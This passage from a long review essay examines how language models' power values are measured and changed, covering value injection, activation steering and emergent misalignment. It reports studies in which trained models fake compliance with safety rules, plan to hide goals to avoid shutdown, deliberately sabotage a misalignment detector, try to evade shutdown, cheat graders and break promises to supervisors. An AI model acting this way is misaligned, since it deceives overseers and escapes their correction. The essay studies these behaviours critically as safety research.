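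The two studies do agree that reasoning before answering makes little difference to models' power scores. Zhang and colleagues found an average change of −0.014. In Value Portrait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on power without extended reasoning and −0.37 with it, although its benevolence score rose from 0.65 to 0.95.

### Trained politeness

Any low power score may reflect developers' training of models to sound kind. Han and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and safety training produce the pattern, and differences between versions fit this view. The September 2024 release of Mistral Small scored −0.22 on benevolence and −0.02 on power, while the January 2025 release scored 0.92 and −0.20.

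A value can be real even if a model learned it in training, just as some children whose parents teach them not to boast become modest adults. It depends on whether the training changed the model's conduct or only its answers to questions about itself.

Politeness is most likely to distort a model's answers when the purpose of a question is obvious. Few assistants would agree that they want to control other people, for example. Value Portrait is less exposed to this problem because a model is unlikely to guess that an answer about love counts towards power. GPT-4o had trouble with such links. When Han and colleagues asked it to write answers that expressed a given value, only 9 of 80 correlated with the intended value in people. To express power, it advised a lonely person to seek out influential circles and gain recognition, which Han and colleagues judged forced and exaggerated. Plain advice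 to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues correlated with power at .37.

Only a pattern among human raters connects these less obvious items with power, and nobody has shown that it holds among models. Someone who wants authority may also like a certain kind of advice about loneliness, but a model's opinion of that advice may have nothing to do with how it would use authority. Researchers therefore have to choose between obvious questions, which invite polite answers, and less obvious ones, whose meaning for a model is uncertain.

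Instructions can also change the scores easily. Han and colleagues told GPT-4o that it valued power and gave it Schwartz's definition. Its power score rose more than any other, its achievement score rose by 0.49 and its universalism score fell by 1.10, much as the circle of values predicts. GPT-4o can evidently reproduce the way a power-minded person thinks. Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to raise Qwen2.5-7B's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. They also found that power was among the values that changed most with the situation, while benevolence and universalism hardly changed. A low score therefore describes the role a model plays by default, and a company that deploys the model can assign it another role in a sentence.

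### From answers to actions

Some researchers ask models to make choices instead of describing themselves. LitmusValues, a 2025 test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, uses dilemmas involving risks such as power-seeking, in which an AI system has to pick one of two actions that serve different values. The researchers inferred each model's priorities from the values it chose most often, and found that these priorities helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate set of harmful requests. Even a value as innocent as care could predict risk, so a test that measured only power would miss some cases. The choices are hypothetical, however, and an agent with real access might choose differently.

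*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes several earlier comparisons of what models say with what they do. ValueActionLens, by Shen and colleagues, compares a model's stated values with the actions it chooses. Xu and colleagues found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it, whether the subject is opinion, ethics or the application of a theory. Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals reflected their preferences, but that these preferences had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks.

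Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a preference makes a model work harder. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one policy or another. They calculated a ranking of outcomes for each model from these choices. The rankings were coherent and correctly predicted an average of 94% of choices not used to calculate them.

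The models then entered an imaginary competition in which they had to write an essay, summarize a grant proposal, report on a technical failure or translate a Chinese text into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

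| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Promising models a preferred outcome did not reliably change the quality of their work across 8,400 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. A direct plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to do better. A model can therefore have a stable ranking of outcomes that has no detectable effect on how hard it tries.

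None of these preferences concerned power, so the experiment does not show that a preference for power would have as little effect. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, though that cannot fully explain the result, since they did worse work when success would benefit a harmful cause. More importantly, effort is only one way a preference can influence conduct. The fear about power values mostly concerns what an agent does with access, money or subordinates. The results of Slama and colleagues on advice and refusals suggest that preferences may matter more in decisions like these than in the quality of an essay.

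### What a low power score licenses

A low power score in Value Portrait shows only that the model, in its default role, did not favour the answers that power-minded people favour, compared with its ratings of the other items. This is evidence about expressed values. It provides little evidence about public image, because the human power scores behind the test come from the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has no items for face.

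How much a low score should reassure us about a model's values depends on how many models would score low anyway. Suppose that one model in ten holds power values, that 95% of the models without them score low, and that training has taught 80% of the models with them to score low too. A low score then reduces the probability that a model holds power values from 10% to only about 8.6%, while a high score raises it to about 31%. These figures are invented, but as long as developers train models to sound modest, a low score is likely to be weaker evidence than a high one, which deserves investigation.

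The questionnaires are still useful for comparing versions of the same model. If a developer asks the same questions in the same way before and after a round of training, a sudden rise in the power score is an easily obtained sign that something has changed. A low score would be evidence of safety only if, across many models, low scores predicted conduct such as handing back access when a task is done.

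## Experiments that train a model to value power

Questionnaires reveal little about how a value affects a model's behavior. Researchers can learn more by changing a model's values and checking what else changes, but few such experiments single out power. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did so, and found that versions of a model trained to value power produced more hate speech but were less likely to help with deception and violence.

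### A model for each of 154 value profiles

Choi and colleagues trained 154 copies of Llama-2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, each on a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Fourteen profiles were artificial. Ten of them gave one value the top rating of 6 and every other value a 1, and four did the same for a group of neighbouring values, such as power and achievement. The other 140 profiles came from the ten real respondents to the European Social Survey whose answers were closest to each artificial profile. Only 11 of the 154 profiles therefore centre on power alone, and the real respondents have unusually lopsided priorities.

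Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) developed the training method, value injection, for a harmless purpose in *From Values to Opinions*. Because large surveys are expensive, they hoped that a model with a person's values could predict that person's opinions and behaviour. The model first learns to write arguments about social issues that fit a given value profile, using about 8,000 arguments labelled with the values behind them. It then learns to state how far it agrees with statements about values, given that profile.

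Choi and colleagues checked the result by giving each model the 40-item PVQ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.108 when they only described the profile in a prompt. The square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so the models' scores still typically differed from the intended scores by more than a quarter of the scale. The check is also rather easy, because the second stage of training resembles a questionnaire.

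The models then took four safety tests. In two of them, they completed 3,000 openings that tend to lead to toxic language and 17,700 unfinished sentences about people from groups that are often disliked. In the other two, they responded to harmful instructions, 330 from a collection called HEx-PHI and 700 from one called BeaverTails. Both collections sort the instructions by type of harm.

### More toxic text on average

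| Training | Openings with at least one toxic completion in ten | Negative completions about social groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| None, with a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Following instructions (Alpaca data) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Following instructions (Dolly data) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Correcting grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Summarising dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value injection | 30.9% | 18.5% |

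Value injection produced the most toxic language. But the 30.9% figure is an average over all 154 models, including those that value benevolence and universalism, so it isn't evidence about power in particular.

Choi and colleagues argue that the models write in line with their injected values, which can amplify harm. Offensive training data does not seem to be the cause, since a classifier gave only five of the more than 8,000 arguments a toxicity score above 50%. A simpler possible explanation is that training a model to argue one side of divisive issues makes it write more heatedly, whatever its values. Training another copy on the same arguments, with a flat profile that favours no value, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

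Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training three newer assistants on the innocuous Dolly data substantially increased their harmfulness on HEx-PHI. Other fine-tuned models are therefore a fairer comparison than the model before fine-tuning. On the sentences about social groups, training on dialogue summaries reduced safety more than value injection did.

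Value injection did not make Llama-2's responses to harmful instructions more harmful on average. Choi and colleagues compared average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, for three types of request. Llama-2 without value injection scored 4.31 on adult content, 3.51 on deception and 3.94 on political campaigning. The value-trained models scored 4.10, 3.43 and 3.50, even though this comparison used the models whose main value had the strongest link with each harm. Llama-2 evidently complied with many such requests before value injection.

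The damage may also depend on the size of the model. A smaller check used 56 profiles on Gemma-3, a newer model family from Google. Value injection raised the share of negative completions about social groups from 6.8% to 19.6% in the version with 1 billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the version with 27 billion. Results from an old 7-billion-parameter model, tested only in English, are weak evidence about current systems.

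### What went with power

To isolate single values, Choi and colleagues used a regression across the 154 models to relate each value's weight in the profile to the share of harmful responses of each type. More weight on power was associated with more hate speech and discrimination, but with less abuse, deception, physical violence, terror and privacy violation. In one example of hate speech, a model that valued power answered a contemptuous question about Black History Month by denying that the people concerned were worth anything.

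They explain the hate speech result with psychology, since demeaning others can be a way to assert dominance. For the other harms, they point to the training data, where many of the arguments labeled "power" are for preventing violence. In their view, the model came to treat violence, deception and invasions of privacy as threats to its authority.

The second explanation is plausible for violence. An argument for a stronger police force could well be labeled "power", and a model that imitates such arguments learns to defend public order. But the model's "power" would then differ from the value that psychologists measure. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people's power values were associated with more interpersonal violence. The explanation is less plausible for deception and privacy violation, which an ambitious person might find useful. Retraining the models without the arguments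 against violence would test the explanation directly, because the negative links should disappear if it is correct.

The results fit the circle of values poorly. Achievement is next to power on the circle but was associated with less hate speech. Universalism, on the opposite side, was associated with more deception, which the researchers admit is hard to explain. A regression that includes all ten values at once need not reproduce the circle exactly, but chance may also explain some of the mismatch. Ten values and 25 types of harm give 250 coefficients, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% test even if values made no difference. The 154 profiles are also variations on only 14 types, so they contain less information than 154 independent profiles would. The link with hate speech and discrimination is the more credible half of the result, because the two harms are closely related and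 the direction of the link matches psychological research.

Choi and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to disregard a value. This lowered average harmfulness by between 0.74 and 1.65 points in the value-trained models, more than a standard safety prompt did. But they tested it only on self-direction (for adult content) and universalism (for deception and political campaigning), the values with the strongest positive links in HEx-PHI, and not on power. The sentence also lowered the untrained model's scores a little, so it may work partly as a general call for caution. An instruction to disregard an unrelated value, such as tradition, would have been a useful control. For power, the method could backfire. If valuing power really made the models less willing to help with deception, telling them to disregard it should make them more willing.

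### Steering a model towards power

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, obtained results that fit the circle much better. They left the model's parameters alone and changed its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. First they collected answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to some 26,000 user questions and sorted them by whether they expressed power. They then averaged the activations over each group of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents power, and adding a multiple of it pushes the model towards that value:

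steered activation = ordinary activation + α × power direction

With α set to 4, the steered model played the text games in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that counts power-seeking and ethical violations. The changes below are relative to the unsteered model.

| Direction | Source of the direction | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Answers under an instruction to value power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
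| Power | Ordinary answers | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence | Answers under an instruction to value benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence | Ordinary answers | −3.2% | −9.8% |

One would roughly expect steering towards power to increase power-seeking, so the rise in violations is more informative. General damage to the model cannot easily explain that rise, because steering towards benevolence had the opposite effect.

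These results may differ from the mixed Llama-2 results because the tests differed. The games let a model gain power through its own choices, whereas HEx-PHI measures whether it helps someone else do harm. The models also learned "power" from different material, answers to everyday questions in one case and arguments about public issues in the other. Han and colleagues' result is better evidence that a power-minded agent would mistreat people, though it comes from one small model in fictional games.

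### How changing one value moves others

Few actions involve only one value. A volunteer who organises a queue exercises authority and also helps people, so training that changes a model's attitude to authority may also change its attitude to helping. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) propose a measure of such side effects. They used a language model to write 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries. Each scene has two possible actions for each of 56 terms from Schwartz's original survey, one that expresses the term and one that goes against it. The model under test rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to change one of its values. The researchers then convert the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values.

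The change in the target value's average score is the gain. For side effects, Chen and Shen record how much each value's score changes from sample to sample and calculate the correlation R between the changes in every pair of values. The tax on a value u combines its correlations with the other values w, and the overall tax combines all of them:

tax(u) = √(sum of R(u, w)² over all w)

overall tax = √(sum of R(u, w)² over all u and w) / √10

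The tax is a correlation, so it does not measure how far other values move. If making a model value power less also lowered its benevolence by the same amount everywhere, the tax would not reflect the loss. Chen and Shen define a separate measure of such shifts, the average change in another value per unit of gain. The tax also counts welcome and unwelcome side effects in the same way.

The experiments on power tested only suppression, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains a model to value power more. A positive gain seems to mean that the score moved in the intended direction, which for power is down.

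| Model | Method of suppressing power | Gain | Overall tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Eight examples in the prompt | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Eight examples in the prompt | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight examples in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Eight examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning on examples | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.09 | 0.14 |

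The last two rows are averages over six points in training. Chen and Shen write that fine-tuning on examples gives the higher gain, but in their figures for power it gives the lower one.

The taxes are small. An overall tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the changes in two values, assuming the sum leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. Finding out how much of this is noise would require comparing it with the effect of a prompt that targets no value.

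In one of Chen and Shen's examples, set at a free health fair, a model at first chose to guide families to the services and offered to watch their children. After prompts that suppressed power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage. Chen and Shen picked the example because the change was large, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does illustrate that taking charge is sometimes the kind thing to do, so a developer who trains an assistant to avoid power may also make it less useful.

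### Side effects of benign values

Values that sound harmless can also have side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight versions of three open model families, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 values that included empathy, honesty and creativity but not power. They took pairs of answers from public datasets, used a language model to label the values in each answer, and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. Training then rewarded that answer. In the main tests, a prompt also told the model to express the value.

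Training on any of the 15 values made the models more inclined to express empathy and validate the user. Models trained to value empathy or honesty refused more harmful requests, while those trained to value violence or deception refused fewer, and those trained to value creativity refused the fewest. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

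Two features of the training data make the result for creativity less surprising. First, the training set for violence had only 637 pairs and barely worked. At the standard setting, the models expressed violence in about 3% of their answers, compared with 22% for creativity. Second, in nearly half of the creativity pairs, training rewarded the answer that the original dataset marked as worse, and some of those answers may have been marked worse because they were unsafe. This second feature cannot fully explain the result, because training also rewarded the answer marked as worse in more than half of the honesty pairs.

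These effects are much milder than emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Of these effects, the increase in validation is the most relevant to power values. A developer who wants an assistant to be open-minded or fair may end up with one that encourages a user's wish for admiration.

### Fitting an assistant to a status-minded user

Value injection is a way of fitting a model to a person, and people disagree about whether companies should do this for those who prize power. Suppose a manager cares a great deal about rank and reputation. An assistant with the same priorities might suggest a grander job title, draft emails that claim most of the credit for a project, and advise against admitting a mistake in front of rivals. The manager may be delighted with this help even though it harms colleagues.

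The first argument for such an assistant is that no default is neutral. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that models adapt more readily to users who value the welfare of others than to those who value their own success and power. Its methods improve the fit for both groups, but part of the gap remains. If status-minded users are doing nothing wrong, they get worse service because their values are unfashionable. People already hire agents, coaches and lawyers to advance their interests. A company that decided which lawful ambitions deserve help would also be exercising considerable power.

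The main objection is that the user's consent does not cover anyone else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives an exact definition of the cost when many people share one model. The effect of person n on person m is the difference that n's data makes to m's welfare U:

effect of n on m = U(m, model trained with n's data) − U(m, model trained without n's data)

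A person's welfare here is the sum of the model's effects, weighted by that person's preferences. Suppose a manager's ratings make a shared office assistant more deferential to rank by 0.2 and less careful to credit junior staff by 0.1. A junior colleague who gives deference a weight of −1 and credit a weight of 2 then loses 0.4. A second manager, who gives deference a weight of 1 and does not care about credit, gains 0.2.

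Giving each person a separate model would remove this effect, because the manager's ratings would no longer change the colleague's assistant. It would not improve the emails and might make them worse, because the manager's assistant would no longer have to suit anyone else.

Personalisation may also harm the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but concedes that it could lock people into their present values because they never consider alternatives. It also notes that systems can infer health, finances and political views from seemingly innocuous preferences. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* says that users must first give informed consent and be able to withdraw it, and acknowledges that the same technique can be used to persuade people. Sellers, for example, could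 use a profile that shows a craving for recognition.

Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can fit an assistant to a user's goals without changing how it treats other people. Lawyers do something similar, since they take their client's side but may not lie to the court. If developers can do the same, the manager could have an ambitious assistant that still refuses to deceive or demean colleagues, and the objection would be much weaker. The link between power and hate speech in Llama-2 and the extra violations in the steered Qwen model both suggest that this separation does not happen automatically. However, neither experiment tried to enforce it or measured effects on a real third party. A better test would have assistants with different value profiles negotiate over a shared budget, and would record what the other side gets. This would be closer to the experiments that put power-prompted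 agents in groups.

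## Training that produces dominance nobody asked for

Choi and colleagues set out to make their models value power. Developers almost never want that, so the more realistic worry is that a model becomes domineering while learning something else. This can happen only if the model already behaves that way occasionally and training favours either that behaviour or something that tends to accompany it.

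### What human text supplies

Human writing is full of kings, tycoons and fictional computers that turn on their crews. A model that learns to continue such text also learns which opinions and habits go with which kind of person, and a small cue can then lead it to adopt a whole character. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model began to behave like a 19th-century person in general. It adopted the period's social ranking and asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home, although nobody had trained it on the position of women.

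Language models were already stating wishes for power in 2022. That year, for the paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a language model to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. Larger models expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and protect their goals from change, and more training from human feedback strengthened models' stated desire to avoid shutdown. The models were answering short questions, and their answers had no consequences.

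Later assistants answer differently. Most models in Value Portrait scored low on power. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 what it would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and its answers showed no measurable harmful intentions. But further training can bring back the earlier kind of answer.

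### What raters reward

Raters' choices between a chatbot's answers can reflect values that nobody listed. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) investigates which values this kind of data contains. Five annotators sorted 6,501 examples from a public Anthropic dataset into seven categories that the researchers had derived from articles in philosophy, ethics and science studies journals.

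| Category | Share | A user's request in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | How to rob a dentist (implied) |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | An insulting comparison of Latinos with animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | How to feel at ease around people |
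| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | How to lose ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | How to buy a slave |

The annotators agreed well, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the audit cannot show whether the data reward power, because it has no category for power. Obi and colleagues put wealth under well-being, with health and peace. The request to buy a slave is clearly a wish to control another person, yet it is counted under justice and rights. In that example, the assistant only asks whether the user is sure.

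Many of the labels seem to reflect the topic of the conversation more than the quality of the answer. This is a problem because training from human feedback depends on the difference between the answers raters chose and the ones they rejected. When Obi and colleagues labeled the entire dataset with a classifier, the chosen and rejected answers had almost the same mix of labels. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76% of both.

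The raters may have had no preference between values, but the method would probably have missed one anyway. The two versions of a conversation are usually identical up to the last answer, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. If it started at the beginning, as such classifiers normally do, it never reached the last answer in longer conversations. To audit for power values, researchers would have to compare the two answers directly and judge which is more boastful, more deferential to rank or more eager to take control.

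*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a language model used as a judge can pass its traits to the model it scores. In one set of 96 runs, the trained model produced only numbers, and a judge with a particular persona scored them. The trained model still picked up the judge's trait, although its output changed very little overall. If a desire for power can pass between models this way, reading the training data won't reveal it.

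### Traits that accompany reward

A trait can spread even if no rater likes it, provided that it often occurs together with something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers added a trait that was correlated with quality. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, closely predicted how common the trait became during training. In simplified form, it says:

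change in the trait's average level ∝ covariance between the trait and reward

Suppose that customer service answers that solve the problem also tend to order the customer about. Rewarding solved problems will then make the model bossier, even though a polite solution would have received the same reward. But if none of the model's answers are bossy to begin with, training cannot reinforce the trait. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can only act on motives the model tries out.

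*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict what happens to a language model in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries many answers and developers strengthen those that score well. The prediction needs the share π of answers that show a behaviour beforehand, and the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, g:

rate of change of ln(π / (1 − π)) ≈ constant × g × π(1 − π)

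If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. Rare behaviour therefore grows slowly unless it earns a very high reward, and removing most of it beforehand gives a developer considerably more time. Removing it does not guarantee safety, since the report also found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common behaviours are. Neither work measured power values, so how strongly dominance accompanies reward in real training remains unknown.

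### From insecure code to tyrants

The best-known example of an unwanted trait spreading is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described in a 2025 paper that later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user, then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model suggested that a bored user try expired medications and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

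In the control conditions, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws were identical in that version, so the damage must come from what they imply about the assistant who writes them.

Some of the misaligned answers were about domination, including claims that AI should enslave humans. But the 20% covers every kind of misaligned answer, so we can infer little from it about how often domination came up. The questions also encouraged such answers. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another asked for its thoughts on humans and AI. Different questions could have led the same model to talk about domination much less often.

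Vaugrante and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on the insecure code and others on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then retrained them on secure code or correct answers. They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, and also asked the models about their intentions and character. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three sizes. The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness.

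| Measure | First training set | After first training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmfulness of answers | Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | Wrong trivia | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Stated harmful intentions | Insecure code | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | Wrong trivia | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | Insecure code | 0.36 | 0.23 |

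Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, so the harmfulness scores are higher than typical answers would get. They conclude that models can report on their own alignment, and across 15 models harmfulness and self-rating were highly correlated, at .79. But corrective training on trivia nearly eliminated the stated intentions while the models' answers remained fairly harmful. This gap appeared mainly in the two smaller models, since harmfulness in the largest fell to 0.18. A developer who relied on a questionnaire after such training could easily declare a model safe too early.

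In one of the self-ratings, the model rated whether it was trusted or feared, which comes close to dominance. For the largest model trained on wrong trivia, the six self-ratings ranged from 0.56 for "evil" to 0.89 for "unhelpful", so it also described itself as more feared than trusted. The high score for "unhelpful" is unsurprising because the model had learned to give wrong answers. When the researchers asked open questions about its goals, they saw power-seeking, hostility to humans and deception. They do not report how often these appeared, because many answers were too ambiguous or random to classify.

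### When the narrow task is cheating

Training on insecure code is unusual, but companies can teach a model to cheat by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, usually by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also cheated in new situations, wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to evade shutdown. These results link reward hacking to talk of power more directly than most, although the dictatorship fantasies were only text.

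Anthropic has also studied reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Its researchers took a model fresh from pretraining, told it about ways to cheat the scoring, and had it practise on coding tasks that the company uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and fake compliance with safety rules. One sample of its reasoning listed hacking Anthropic's servers as its real goal and included a plan to hide this to avoid shutdown. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

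Further training from human feedback made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks. Changing the instructions during training to permit the hacks worked better and sharply reduced misalignment, whereas instructions that strictly forbade the hacks increased it.

A later Anthropic experiment had a more reassuring result. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and nicknamed it "Hacker Opus". Astral Codex Ten reports that it cheated inventively but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only when they told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. The two Anthropic studies differ in several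 ways, and it is unclear which difference limited the damage. One possibility is that Hacker Opus already had a settled character, which a model fresh from pretraining lacks.

### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that the narrow training shifts the model towards a character it already represents. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably unscrupulous in other ways too, and the model's training data describes many such people. This explains why the purpose of the act matters so much. Writing flawed code to teach a class, or using a trick that the rules of a game allow, does not suggest a bad character.

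In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, using a method that breaks them down into thousands of separate features. One feature, which they associate with a toxic persona, became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored alignment.

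Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards. The shifts in activations on training prompts also overlapped considerably with those on test prompts. Both findings suggest that the outcome depends on what the model contained before the training.

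Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues put more weight on simplicity. In their account, a general tendency to do harm fits the training examples more efficiently than a rule that applies only to code or medicine, so training finds it first. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule but could not get better broad alignment at a similar training loss, which fits this view. The two accounts are compatible, because the general solution may be so efficient because the model has already learned a villainous character. Hacker Opus is harder to reconcile with either account, since its bad behaviour stayed confined to graded tasks.

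If the character account is right, models would usually pick up power themes as part of a villainous character. The results on moral questionnaires fit this. After training on wrong trivia, the GPT-4.1 models tended to move to the opposite side from the original models across moral dimensions, with the clearest change on care versus harm. That looks like a complete reversal of a nice assistant's character, because a model that had acquired ambition in particular should change most on questions of rank and control.

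Training can also lead to quite different characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards, mostly on moral dilemmas and questions about itself. Sixty runs from the same starting point produced personas that included a lover of the universe, a Party loyalist and a machine that awarded itself top marks. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but its results don't suggest that models choosing their own rewards drift reliably towards domination.

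Good traits can spread too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. It also became harder to corrupt with harmful fine-tuning.

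### Wanting a high score

A model may cheat only to get a good score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a motive as a pattern in a model that favours actions the model expects to lead to some result. A reward-seeker favours actions it expects to lead to high reward, and Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of similar motives. A power-seeker would favour actions that lead to control. Reward-seekers and power-seekers can behave alike for a long time, just as a student who wants good grades and one who wants to run the school may both study hard.

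It is also hard to tell a reward-seeker from a model that simply wants to do what its developers intend, because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, they made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

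gap = rate of broken promises if the grader prefers completion − rate if the grader prefers honesty

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader prefers completion | Grader prefers honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

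The later version was therefore much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. This does not show that the documents taught it to lie, since it broke the promise about as often before it had read any. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader preferred honesty. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to honesty.

Their tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, support the same conclusion. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

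In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was a course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training creates reward-seekers.

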